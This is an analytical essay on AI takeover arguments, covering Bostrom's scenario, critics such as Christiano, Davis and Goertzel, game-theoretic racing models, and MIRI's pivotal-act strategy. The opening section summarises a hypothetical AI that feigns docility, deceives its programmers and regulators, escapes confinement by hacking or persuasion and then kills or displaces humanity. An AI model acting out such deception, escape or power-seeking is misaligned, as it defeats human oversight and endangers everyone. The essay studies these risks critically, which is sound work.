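In the *covert preparation* phase, the AI makes a long-term plan and may hide its progress from the programmers by pretending to be cooperative and docile. If they have confined it to an isolated computer, it escapes by hacking or by persuading someone to let it out. It can then earn or steal money, acquire more hardware, and get people to act for it in the physical world by paying or tricking them. In an example Bostrom borrowed from Yudkowsky, the AI designs proteins, orders the DNA for them by post,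 and gets a gullible person to mix the results into a primitive form of nanotechnology. Only the science requires superhuman skill, since human swindlers already find gullible people on the internet.

The *overt implementation* phase starts when the AI is strong enough that it no longer needs secrecy. It might begin with a strike that kills everyone, perhaps using a weapon the AI has already spread around the world in undetectable amounts. If humans are no threat to the AI, it might ignore them and cover the planet with solar panels and factories, which would kill them anyway. Bostrom warned readers not to take the details seriously, because a superintelligence would probably think of a better plan.

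In this scenario, the AI is the one keeping secrets. Its programmers may have published everything they know and reported to a regulator every week, but the AI deceives them too. If a government nationalised the project, the AI would deceive the government instead. How well human organisations keep secrets is therefore little evidence of whether an AI could.

The scenario also deals less well with physical obstacles than with human ones. In an endnote, Bostrom acknowledged that a superintelligence's advantage in technology research might depend on its access to laboratories, to the extent that clever design can't replace experiments. If experiments take months, so does the covert phase, and the AI has to avoid discovery throughout.

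### Is one project too small?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in a short dissent in Grace's post on chapter 5 that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or an alliance. In his view, a small group with better technology does further research more slowly than everyone else together, unless its technology is good enough to make up for its size. The group also has a strong reason to sell or lease the technology, because it is worth more when more people use it.

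Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. In the comments he added that even then it would produce only a modest fraction of total output. If productivity means output per dollar of budget, the team would produce $10 trillion a year, about an eighth of a world economy then worth roughly $80 trillion. If it became only 1,000 times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. In an endnote about specialised AI, Bostrom similarly calculated that a system earning several billion dollars a year would still be about four orders of magnitude smaller than the world economy.

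A commenter called diegocaleiro replied that a project doesn't need half of the world's output to take over. It might only need to match the armies of the northern hemisphere, say, or steal wealth faster than others create it. Another commenter cited the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, where a few hundred men defeated millions. Others answered that epidemics and large numbers of local allies had helped the Spaniards.

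Christiano answered that theft works only for someone who is better at it than everyone else, and that AI looked more suited to production than to war. He thought a dominant company was more likely to have its assets seized by force than to rob the world without serious consequences. But he conceded that the importance of different resources might change abruptly. If AI research suddenly became most of what mattered, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could have 90%. He also agreed that very fast growth in ability would probably bring a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it surprised the world.

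Christiano and Bostrom mainly disagreed about whether such a jump is likely, and Bostrom's growth curves can't settle that. On his illustrative curve from the first section, ability grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months, then reaches 10,000 times its starting level less than a day later. Readers who accept the curve will think Christiano's requirement is easy to meet, while others will take this speed as a sign that the curve is no longer meaningful by that point.

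Brundage's mostly favourable review, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), quoted a related objection from the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson argued that intelligence is a name for being good at many mental tasks using many separate modules, so there is no single place where one project could improve it much faster than the rest of the world. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* is a later reply to people who think a winner would have to out-innovate everyone else combined.

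Grace also raised a problem about ownership. All the copies of one AI might together be far more capable than humanity without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage, because different customers might control different copies, as usually happens with new technology. She suggested that the inventor of writing would have been unwise to keep it secret and try to seize power with it, even if that plan had looked promising. The story requires the project to have a reason to keep its AI to itself. A fast takeoff is more likely to provide one than a slow takeoff, because a company that has to fund years of research needs customers.

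### Does more intelligence bring more power?

Bostrom began chapter 6 by claiming that humans dominate the Earth because their brains have a slightly larger set of abilities than other animals' brains. A much greater gain in intelligence could therefore bring enormous power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) disagreed in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, pointing out that the much larger growth in brain size before humans brought no comparable gain in power. Bostrom had compared a superintelligence's relation to a human with a human's relation to a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if it were more like an elephant's relation to a mouse.

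Brundage also quoted the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who used elephants to question whether anyone can build a superintelligence at all, whereas Davis questioned how much one could do. Bengio argued that elephants and whales have bigger brains than humans but are not superintelligent, perhaps because intelligence runs into a wall of rapidly growing complexity, and that AI might hit the same wall.

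MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015) is a reply to claims that Davis attributed to Bostrom, including the claim that intelligence is a potentially infinite quantity measurable by a single number. Bostrom's text gives little support to that reading. He wrote that if we learned that an AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do, and he listed the six superpowers because no single score would be informative. Davis's main point still applies to each of the six. For example, an AI could be far better at strategy than any human and still lose to a weaker strategist with an army.

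*Superintelligence 8* raises a related doubt about where human power comes from. People 20,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today but very little of their power. The growth since then has been in culture, the knowledge and tools that each generation passes on to the next. Perhaps intelligence matters only up to the level at which culture can accumulate. A commenter objected that even Stone Age humans had spread over most of the planet, while chimpanzees had not.

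The cultural explanation is less reassuring than it looks, because an AI could be very good at accumulating culture. It would start with ours, since it can read what humans have written, and its copies could share new skills as fast as they can exchange files. Davis is right that power need not grow in proportion to intelligence, but an AI could take over even so if its gain in power were large enough to beat the opposition. One species' rise to dominance is too little evidence to estimate how large that gain would be.

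### Goertzel's critique

Ben Goertzel, who leads an open-source project to build general AI, agreed with Bostrom on more points than most critics did. He thought superintelligence was possible and expected it to follow human-level AI within years rather than decades. In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, Goertzel (2015) objected mainly that Bostrom showed that terrible outcomes were possible and then wrote as if they were probable.

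One of Goertzel's examples is the book's description of a fast takeoff, in which humans have no time to act before "the game is already lost". Goertzel asked why it should be a game, and why humans should have lost it, when a fast takeoff might equally produce a benevolent AI or one that left for somewhere else. His complaint about the tone is fair, but he misquoted the sentence as saying that nobody notices anything unusual. Bostrom wrote that nobody "need" notice, which presents this only as a possibility.

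Goertzel's other main target was what he called "vanguardism", the idea that only a small elite can build superintelligence safely. He found it in Bostrom's remarks about an isolated international project, which might in principle employ a single scientist on behalf of all humanity. Goertzel read this as a proposal, but in the passages he quoted, Bostrom was describing what such a project would require and what was possible in principle. The underlying worry is still a good one. Goertzel quoted the Ethiopian writer Hruy Tsegaye, who called the idea a "highway to tyranny" and expected whoever had guns and money to control the few who controlled the AI. Tsegaye was describing a takeover by people, which Bostrom's security measures do nothing to prevent.

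Goertzel preferred open-source development because he thought it would lead to several AIs that balance one another. He admitted that bad actors could copy the code, and that it was debatable whether several AIs would be safer than one. Openness helps followers keep up, as he hoped, but by Bostrom's reasoning about small projects, it may also let an unknown team add the last missing idea to everyone else's published work and win by surprise. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom later judged the short-term effects of openness mostly beneficial and the long-term effects complex.

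Goertzel also proposed an "AGI Nanny", a temporary AI guardian that would police dangerous technologies while more advanced AI emerged gradually. If the nanny could do this everywhere and nobody could overrule it, it would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition. So Goertzel, a critic who wanted many balanced AIs, also considered something close to a single dominant power, for much the same reasons Bostrom gave in 2005.

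### The seven assumptions in the book

Bostrom argued at length for self-acceleration and thought that a takeoff, if it came, would probably be explosive. He made one project's chance of getting far ahead depend on the length of the takeoff, instead of assuming a large lead. He considered such a lead nearly certain in a fast takeoff, uncertain in a moderate one and unlikely in a slow one.

In Bostrom's account, secrecy is necessary only during the AI's covert phase. He thought a human project could keep a moderate takeoff secret, but that news of a fast one would make little difference. He largely assumed that a lead converts into power, writing that whoever controls the first superintelligence would "probably" have a decisive strategic advantage. This is the assumption Davis and Christiano challenged most. Bostrom doubted that people would be willing to use such an advantage, and thought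 an AI more likely to be.

Bostrom expected governments to seize the project if they understood what was happening. The book's scenario of a human takeover therefore requires either that governments fail to notice in time or that the winner is itself a government. An AI that deceives its operators, however, could take over even if a government had noticed everything except the deception.

Bostrom was more definite about permanence than he had been in 2005. The leader in the six-month example could turn its lead into "permanent control" by disabling its competitors and forming a singleton. He also described an AI colonising space with self-copying probes that check their software so carefully that the original values would survive indefinitely. These checks can stop random changes to the code, but they would not stop a probe from deliberately rewriting its own values, so the argument also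 depends on the AI wanting to keep its original values.

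## "Racing to the precipice": a model of teams competing to be first

*Superintelligence* is mostly about what the winner of a race to build AI could do afterwards. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an eight-page technical report from the year before, models how much safety competing teams would give up to finish first. A journal version followed in 2016. In the model, less hostility between teams makes the outcome safer, and having fewer teams usually does too. More surprisingly, teams may take more risks when they know more about one another's abilities, or even about their own.

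### How the race works

Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The probability that this AI works is the winner's safety level, whatever the other teams chose, and otherwise it causes a disaster.

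A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anybody's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. A team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, while a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

The parameter µ sets how much capability matters compared with skipping safety precautions. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If µ is 0.1, even the weakest team can overtake a careful rival by giving up about a tenth of its safety. If µ is 10, a team that is far behind can't catch up even by dropping every precaution.

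Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. Teams might reach it gradually, as one trims its precautions a little, the others respond, and so on. The result need not be good for any of them.

### Three states of knowledge

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams face the same decision, so they choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

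Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

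se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If µ is at least en, the teams choose complete safety.

With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, both choose s = 1/2. Each then has an expected payoff of 1/4, because it has a 1/2 chance of winning and its AI has a 1/2 chance of working. If both chose complete safety, each would have an expected payoff of 1/2. But neither would stick to that choice, because a team with a completely careful rival gains more by improving its chance of winning than it loses by being less safe.

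In the second case, each team knows its own capability, x, but not the others'. Strong teams are more careful than weak ones, since they can expect to win without taking risks. The most capable team always wins, so disaster is a serious risk only when even that team is weak.

In the third case, everyone knows every team's capability, and only the gap Δ between the top two matters. To win, the second team has to set its safety Δ below the leader's safety level, s, which gives it an expected payoff of s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore raise s as high as Δ/e before the second team would gain by undercutting it.

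The risk of disaster is the average of 1 − s over all possible winners. In the table, K stands for en − e + 1, and no safety level can exceed 1.

| What teams know | Winner's safety level | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) if µ < en, otherwise 0 |
| Their own capability | x/K | 1 − µn/((n + 1)K) if µ < K, otherwise Kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ < e; otherwise add (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) to this |

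### When knowledge adds to the danger

For two teams, the formulas give these risks:

| Enmity e | Spread of capability µ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/2 | 7/9 | 2/3 |

Ignorance is the safest state in every row. A team that doesn't know its own capability can't tell whether it is a weak team that needs to gamble. Once teams know their own strength, the weak ones do gamble. (The risk of exactly 0 in the second row depends on the assumption that complete safety is possible and costs only one point of score.)

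At maximum enmity, private and public information are equally dangerous as long as µ is no more than 1. Above that, public information is more dangerous, and the difference grows. At µ = 10, the risk is about 1.3% with private information and 9.7% with public information. With private information, a disaster is likely only if both teams are weak, but with public information it is likely whenever they are close in capability, which happens much more often.

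The last row shows, by contrast, that public information is safer than private when enmity and µ are both low. If enmity falls to e = 0.01 and µ stays at 0.5, the risk is about 2% with public information but still 67% with private information. The two teams hardly mind losing to each other, but each still wants to avoid a disaster. With private information, a team that became more careful might lose to a slightly weaker and less careful rival, so it keeps its own safety low. With public information, the leader can see that its rival has almost no reason to undercut it on safety, so it can be careful.

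Adding teams never lowers the risk when information is public or absent, but it can when information is private and µ is high, because the best of a larger group of teams is less likely to be weak. With private information and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72% at µ = 1 and lowers it from 3% to 1.3% at µ = 5.

### What this implies for secrecy

Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to share what they know when capability and enmity are both low, and to keep it secret when either is higher. They added in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

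However, secrecy can't produce the no-information case, which is the safest, because a team that hides its abilities from rivals still knows them itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research in 2013 was close to this case, since people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be or which approach would work. A laboratory that can measure its own progress is no longer in that case. Its options are private and public information, and at e = 1 and µ = 2 secrecy lowers the risk only from 5/12 to 1/3.

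The right policy also depends on numbers that nobody has measured. For two teams with e = 0.5, disclosure is safer while µ is below about 1.7, and secrecy is safer above that. The model is therefore good evidence that disclosure can backfire, but a government can't use it to decide whether to require disclosure.

A rule that kept projects secret to discourage racing could also keep governments from noticing a takeover, a risk the model leaves out.

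### What the model takes for granted

The model assumes that being first is hugely valuable. Armstrong and colleagues supposed that the first AI would be very powerful, for reasons like those in *Superintelligence*, and asked how teams would behave if so. A single number, e, represents most of the takeover story. Someone who thinks the winner would rule everyone else permanently should set e near 1, while someone who expects a rival's AI to benefit everyone should set it near 0. The equations work equally well for both values, so they are not evidence for either view.

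A disaster gives every team a payoff of 0, so it harms them all equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. The model also excludes teams that hate each other enough to prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

The model omits several parts of the recurring story. Teams choose once, at the same moment, so AI can't speed up its own development and a follower can't catch up. Teams may lack information about each other, but they can't choose to conceal or fake their progress. No government regulates them, and the winner never uses its AI against anyone.

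A large lead, the second of the seven assumptions, reduces the risk of an accident in this model. When information is public and the gap is at least e, the leader takes every precaution. A runaway leader is therefore the least likely to cause an accident, but it is also the best placed to take over the world. Policies that aim to preserve a lead for the sake of safety may make an accident less likely and a takeover more likely.

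### Adding time

In *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts criticized the 2013 model for leaving out how teams adapt to each other over time and how rewards or punishments might influence them. With a fourth author, they then built their own model in *To regulate or not* (2019). It divides the race into many steps, with some income at each step and a large prize at the end.

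A developer that skips precautions works v times as fast as a careful one and saves the cost of the precautions. But it may suffer a setback that wipes out its gains, which happens with probability p if it skips precautions throughout. At each step it may also get caught and lose that step's income. Some developers are always careful, some never are, and some start carefully and then copy their rival's last move. Developers adopt strategies that have earned others high payoffs.

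When the finish is near, the prize matters far more than the income along the way. If two careless developers race each other, they reach the prize v times as fast as two careful ones, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − p. They therefore earn v(1 − p) times as much per step, and both would be better off being careful if

p > 1 − 1/v

Care spreads through imitation, however, only if

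p > 1 − 1/(3v)

The second condition is stricter because a careless developer who meets a careful one wins the whole prize. At v = 1.5, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. For any risk between them, all the developers would gain if everyone were careful, but carelessness still takes over. This is much the same problem as in the 2013 model, and regulation could solve it.

Han and colleagues concluded that when the risk is below 0.33, developers do better by taking it and regulation could reduce social welfare. They got much the same result when a setback also harmed the other developers. But they measured welfare as the developers' average payoff. The public might not want to accept a 30% chance of disaster for faster progress, so this part of the result is a poor guide to policy on AI that could harm everyone.

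When the end of the race is far off, steady income matters more than the prize. Careful developers and those who copy their rivals then do better than careless ones, unless setbacks and detection are both unlikely. The 2013 result therefore applies best when a race is near its end, or when companies believe it is.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a similar game in pairs. Unsafe development moved a player 1.5 steps per round instead of 1, but raised the player's own chance of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. Most clearly, people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so.

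Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though the evidence for this is weaker than the study's title implies. The effect of race position was barely significant in one of the two main regressions and not significant in the other, and the analysis was not planned in advance. The result fits the 2013 model with public information, in which the second team is less careful than the leader.

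### Adding luck

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, even if the difference is tiny. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed this for a race between two states. If their scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

Here m is the "decisiveness" of the race. At m = 0, luck alone decides the winner, and as m goes to infinity, the model approaches the 2013 model. At m = 6, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, and one with a lead of 0.5 wins about 95%.

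Complete ignorance was still at least as safe as private information. More decisive races were usually more dangerous, since cutting corners helps most when a small lead is enough to win. Public information was riskier than private information only when decisiveness was high. In the paper's main example, with enmity at 0.9, the riskier of the two changed at about m = 6. Two states that know they are level have a strong reason to cut corners if the slightest lead wins, but much less reason if the result depends largely on luck.

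The 2013 warning about disclosure therefore applies to AI only if a small lead almost guarantees victory. That might be true of a breakthrough that one team could complete a week before the others, but it probably isn't true of a long contest in which researchers don't know which ideas will work.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrated both effects with examples from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build missiles. By the time it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4, so better information might have slowed the race. In contrast, information sped up the race when the launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, publicly showed the United States that it was slightly behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one example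 for each combination of secrecy and gap, so the cases provide little evidence about which effect is more common.

The assumption that only the winner's precautions matter also makes the 2013 model look safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues extended the model so that the loser's tests could also cause disasters. With no information, both sides then took fewer precautions, because each carried the full burden of its own precautions but got only part of the benefit.

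A large lead may not be reassuring either. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, lets a state deploy a risky technology before learning to make it safe. A laggard holds back until it has caught up, provided it is weak or the rivalry is moderate. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in an earlier version, a bigger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. In the 2013 model, a leader that is far enough ahead can stop worrying about its rival, because a team that has lost the race cannot cause a disaster.

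### Choosing whether to race

The models above are mainly about how carefully to race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) asked whether two states should race to build superintelligence at all. They were responding to advocates of an American Manhattan Project for AI, who usually assume that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage and that its rivals know this. Katzke and Futerman accepted both assumptions for the sake of argument and tried to show that they make racing a bad idea.

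A rival that expects permanent defeat has reason to attack the project before it is finished or to steal the results, and the project would probably be too large to hide. If the AI can suddenly outmatch every army, its makers will have little time to learn how to control it, and losing control would be catastrophic. If they do control it, the few people in charge will have the same advantage over their own country as over its enemies, which could end the democracy that the project was meant to protect.

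Katzke and Futerman concluded that the race is a trust dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint if the other shows restraint, but prefers to race if the other races. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They illustrated this with payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint and 1 each for a race, while a lone racer gets 2 and the state that held back gets 0. (Their printed table has the 2 and the 0 the other way round, which contradicts the definition in their text.)

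With these payoffs, a state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability q expects 10q from restraint and 2q + (1 − q) from racing. Restraint is better whenever q is more than 1/9. This is why Katzke and Futerman thought inspections could be good enough even if they were far from perfect.

But they also gave an example in which mistrust outweighs the fear of losing control. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers Chinese superiority as bad as losing control, it will build one.

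The argument depends heavily on those payoffs. In the 2013 model with two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, a team gains by cutting corners even against a completely careful rival, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman get a trust dilemma because they rate winning alone far below mutual restraint. A government that wanted to dominate its rivals and was 99% sure it could control the AI might rate winning alone above mutual restraint. It would then be tempted to cheat on any agreement, and weak inspections wouldn't be enough. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) lets the value of winning vary and sets the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%, which is a better way to find out when a pause is in a state's own interest.

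Trust also depends on how quickly each side can see what the other is doing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep improving a dangerous technology until each decides to stop for good. A firm finds out only after a delay that its rival has stopped. If the average delay is too long, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, although both would have stopped if they could see each other's decisions immediately.

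In a companion paper, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the firms can slow down, pause and restart while safety research advances at a constant speed. They race when the danger is low, but when it is higher they can keep pace with safety research without a government forcing them to, because each knows that the other will follow if it speeds ahead.

This restraint is harder to maintain if firms can hide their internal models. Suppose that firms doing safety research advance at half of full speed, and that rivals see a new model only six months after it exists. A firm that breaks the truce can gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before anyone responds. Restraint survives this delay if the danger is great enough, but at moderate levels of danger it survives only if the delay is short. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggested that firms could benefit from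 letting outside evaluators report on their unreleased models.

That is close to the opposite of the 2013 advice for hostile competitors. In a race where everyone chooses once, a team that learns its rival is close can only decide how many corners to cut. When the race continues over time, the team can use the same information to reward restraint and punish cheating. AI companies make repeated decisions, so the later models are more realistic in this respect. But more transparency isn't always better. In one case in *Racing to Ruin*, firms trust each other only moderately, and faster news makes each prefer to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Restraint can then collapse, and it returns only when news becomes faster still.

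### Which results have held up

The 2013 model's finding that has held up best is that competitors can take risks that leave them all worse off. Han and colleagues, Emery-Xu and colleagues, and Fudenberg and Koh all found conditions in which this happens, using quite different models. The later work also shows that competitors can sometimes avoid this outcome, which the 2013 model hardly allowed for. *The IAEA Solution*, for example, describes a self-enforcing bargain in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

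Lower enmity also makes a race safer in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, but this is less clear once firms can respond to each other. In one worked example in *Racing to Ruin*, firms need less transparency to stop racing when a rival's progress hurts their profits more, because an endless race is then worse for both. The claim about information is the least secure, though it still holds for races in which a small lead is enough to win and nobody can react to what they learn.

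*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, gives some support to the claim about the number of teams. It found that dividing an industry among more developers shifts its resources towards speed. Armstrong and colleagues thought the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams would be to encourage them to merge. In their model, a single merged team would have no reason to cut corners. But it would also have no close competitor, and whoever controlled it would be in the position from which the takeover story begins.

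## Pivotal acts and MIRI's 2017 plan

The winner of a race to build AI might use its position only to end the race, and then leave everyone else alone. MIRI came to call this idea a pivotal act, a good action that decisively changes the strategic situation around AI, usually by stopping others from building catastrophic AI. In 2017 MIRI thought that a good future would most likely begin with something like this. Since 2023 it has instead asked governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI.

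### A deliberately narrow term

On Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, Yudkowsky defined a pivotal act as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. This rules out most good deeds. Curing cancer doesn't count, nor does making a billion dollars on the stock market, because neither changes the danger from AI.

Yudkowsky compared AI development to dealing cards from a deck. Most of the cards are ordinary AI systems, and a few are aces, or superintelligences. Dealing ends with a red ace (a good outcome), a black ace (a disaster) or some other card that stops the game. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal, even though the game goes on. A card that slows the dealing by 1% isn't pivotal, and neither is one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51%, although he called the second highly desirable.

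Uploading fifty researchers would qualify as a pivotal act. Suppose an AI can't model human minds in any detail but can build molecular machinery, and its operators have it make a brain scanner. They then run fifty researchers as uploads at 10,000 times normal speed. The researchers might still fail to work out how to make AI safe, but they would get a century of thinking time in less than four days. Without the scanner, they would have been racing the rest of the world at equal speed.

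A theorem-proving oracle would not qualify as pivotal. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI can output only proofs of theorems that people chose beforehand, in the standard axioms of set theory. A machine checks each proof and throws it away, so people learn only that the theorem is provable. The oracle could greatly help mathematicians, but nobody knows of a theorem whose provability would save the world. If someone found a pivotal use for the oracle, MIRI would make it a research priority.

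Yudkowsky kept the definition narrow because he expected people to stretch it. If someone objects that the oracle wouldn't save the world, its defenders can reply that mathematics is relevant to AI safety. In another of his examples, a researcher wants a grant for an easy paper on truck drivers losing their jobs to AI. The researcher could argue that unemployment slows growth, slower growth makes countries more hostile, and hostile countries are more likely to start an AI arms race. Each step may be true, but the paper is still only one of thousands of small influences.

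At first, "pivotal" covered disasters as well. An AI that converted the universe into paperclips was a pivotal event, and so was one that prevented it. By late 2021 researchers mostly used "pivotal act" to mean only good acts, and a colleague changed the Arbital article with Yudkowsky's agreement. The old usage made it hard to discuss how difficult the easiest pivotal act would be, since destroying the world is probably much easier than saving it.

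Many people now use "pivotal act" to mean shutting down every rival AI project. Others apply it to anything that delays AGI by a few years, but a delay fits the definition only if somebody has a good plan for using those years.

### Working backwards from a good future

MIRI (2017) described where such an act might fit in a fundraising post that December, under the heading "strategic background". It worked backward from a good long-run outcome in a chain of eight steps, asking what would most likely have brought about each one, until it reached things people could do at the time.

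1. *Good long-run outcomes.* Nobody can yet say much about what the best future would be. Anyone who rushed to lock one in would probably make catastrophic mistakes.
2. *A stable period.* People therefore need time to improve their judgment and to solve harder problems, such as how to make fully autonomous AI safe.
3. *An end to the acute risk period.* This is MIRI's name for the time in which some actor could cause an existential catastrophe with AI at any moment. While it lasts, people have to make irreversible decisions in a hurry.
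4. *A risk-mitigating technology.* Somebody needs a new technology powerful enough to end the acute risk period.
5. *Task-directed AGI.* The likeliest way to get that technology soon enough is to have an AGI carry out a fairly small set of specific science and engineering tasks.
6. *A minimal aligned AGI.* An AI is aligned if it reliably does what its developers intend. This one should have only the abilities it needs to end the acute risk period, because each further ability makes alignment harder.
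7. *A project that is ahead and careful.* It needs a technological edge, strong secrecy and trustworthy command. Its developers also need to understand which problems each part of their system is solving.
8. *Early steering of research.* Leading researchers have to choose designs that are easy to understand and align, because MIRI expected most other designs to need years of extra work.

MIRI placed its own research at the eighth step. It thought the project in the seventh step could be anything from a small startup to a large multinational collaboration, but it didn't think any existing project met all the conditions.

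The pivotal act would happen in the fourth step. MIRI wrote almost nothing about this step except that several future technologies might be enough, and it promised more detail soon. When a reader later asked for that detail, a MIRI staff member answered that some of the topics were sensitive and that several attempts had failed to produce a text MIRI felt comfortable publishing. Outsiders therefore couldn't judge the act, though they could judge the steps before and after it.

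At least two readers also mistook the list for MIRI's plan to build AGI, and Rob Bensinger of MIRI corrected them in *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*. MIRI meant the list as the course of events that would surprise it least if things went well, so "plan" describes it only loosely. MIRI wanted to help other developers choose better designs.

In "minimal aligned AGI", "minimal" refers to the system's abilities, but at least two other readers had misread the phrase as "minimally aligned AGI", as if developers should do the bare minimum of safety work and then switch the system on. Bensinger explained that developers should over-engineer for safety and keep the system's abilities to a minimum. A good design would still work, or fail safely, if the system turned out much smarter than they had intended.

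MIRI considered the chain the most likely route to a good outcome, but it was not forecasting that the chain would happen, since the most likely of several routes can still be very unlikely.

### What an adequate project would need

MIRI called a project that met the conditions in step seven "operationally adequate". Yudkowsky explained what this would involve in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which he wrote in November 2017 for an AI researcher who had asked what a good project would look like. MIRI published it years later.

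| Requirement | What Yudkowsky considered adequate |
|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Everyone in charge understands the danger, and the board accepts that technical leaders may be ready to erase the AI if the board tries to release it openly |
| Research closure | All staff agree to keep results inside the project, and learn only what they need to know |
| Operational security | Major governments can't steal the code unnoticed without an unusual effort |
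| Commitment to the common good | Leaders care about everyone's welfare, and put avoiding harm ahead of acting on their own good ideas |
| Alignment mindset | The technical leader can invent new safety measures and has almost unlimited influence within the project |
| Resources | The project is two years ahead of everyone else |

Yudkowsky thought the project would need secrecy and a long lead because he expected it to spend at least a year with an AGI that it could not yet trust to perform even a minimal pivotal act. During that time, anyone with the code could remove the safeguards, run the system at full power and destroy the world. A leak of the main ideas might be almost as bad, because a careless rival could then build a dangerous system with a tenth of the labour. A project with only a six-month lead would therefore have to act before its AI was ready or let somebody else finish first.

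The winner in the 2013 racing model only has to build an AI that works, while Yudkowsky's project also has to stop everybody else.

Some of the requirements conflict. Military-grade security would be better than adequate security, but Yudkowsky doubted that a project could get it and keep trustworthy command, because an organisation able to supply it might not share the project's aims. A two-year lead would also give governments a long time to notice that the project was approaching takeoff, and if Bostrom was right, they would then nationalise it.

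Judging who was trustworthy was harder still. Yudkowsky thought that people without the right mindset couldn't recognise it in others. He wrote that getting it into a new project "essentially has to go through trusting me or Nate Soares", who was then MIRI's executive director. Of everyone else in the field, he would have considered only Paul Christiano for technical command. He may have been right about how rare the skill was, but the rest of the world would have had to rely on the word of two or three people that a secret project could be trusted with enormous power.

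### How far this differs from a takeover

The story of a pivotal act is much like that of a takeover up to the act itself. One project gets far ahead, hides its methods and uses its AI to do something that nobody can prevent. The act affects the whole world, and the project doesn't ask permission. Unlike in a takeover, the project is then supposed to stop and leave the large decisions about the future to everyone, during the stable period.

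The chain therefore needs five of the seven assumptions: one project is far ahead, it keeps its work secret, it can turn its lead into power, it is willing to use that power, and others react weakly. It depends less on self-acceleration, because Yudkowsky expected a safe early AGI to have little freedom to modify itself. MIRI also hoped to avoid a permanent advantage, which depends on whether an act strong enough to stop every rival can stay limited.

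The effect of a one-time act tends to wear off. Yudkowsky's best-known example is burning all GPUs, the graphics chips used to train AI. That would stop every project for a while, but factories could make more chips. The project that burned the GPUs would then have to burn the new ones too, or monitor the factories, and either would require a standing authority.

In 2017, Yudkowsky argued that the first task-directed AGI would be far too weak to fight a real superintelligence, so its operators would have to make sure that nobody ever built one. Monitoring other AGI projects closely enough would leave those projects little freedom. If the operators wanted further tasks done, running them on the original system would be simpler and safer. Either way, he expected "a central veto authority" that kept watching everyone and could block any dangerous use of AGI.

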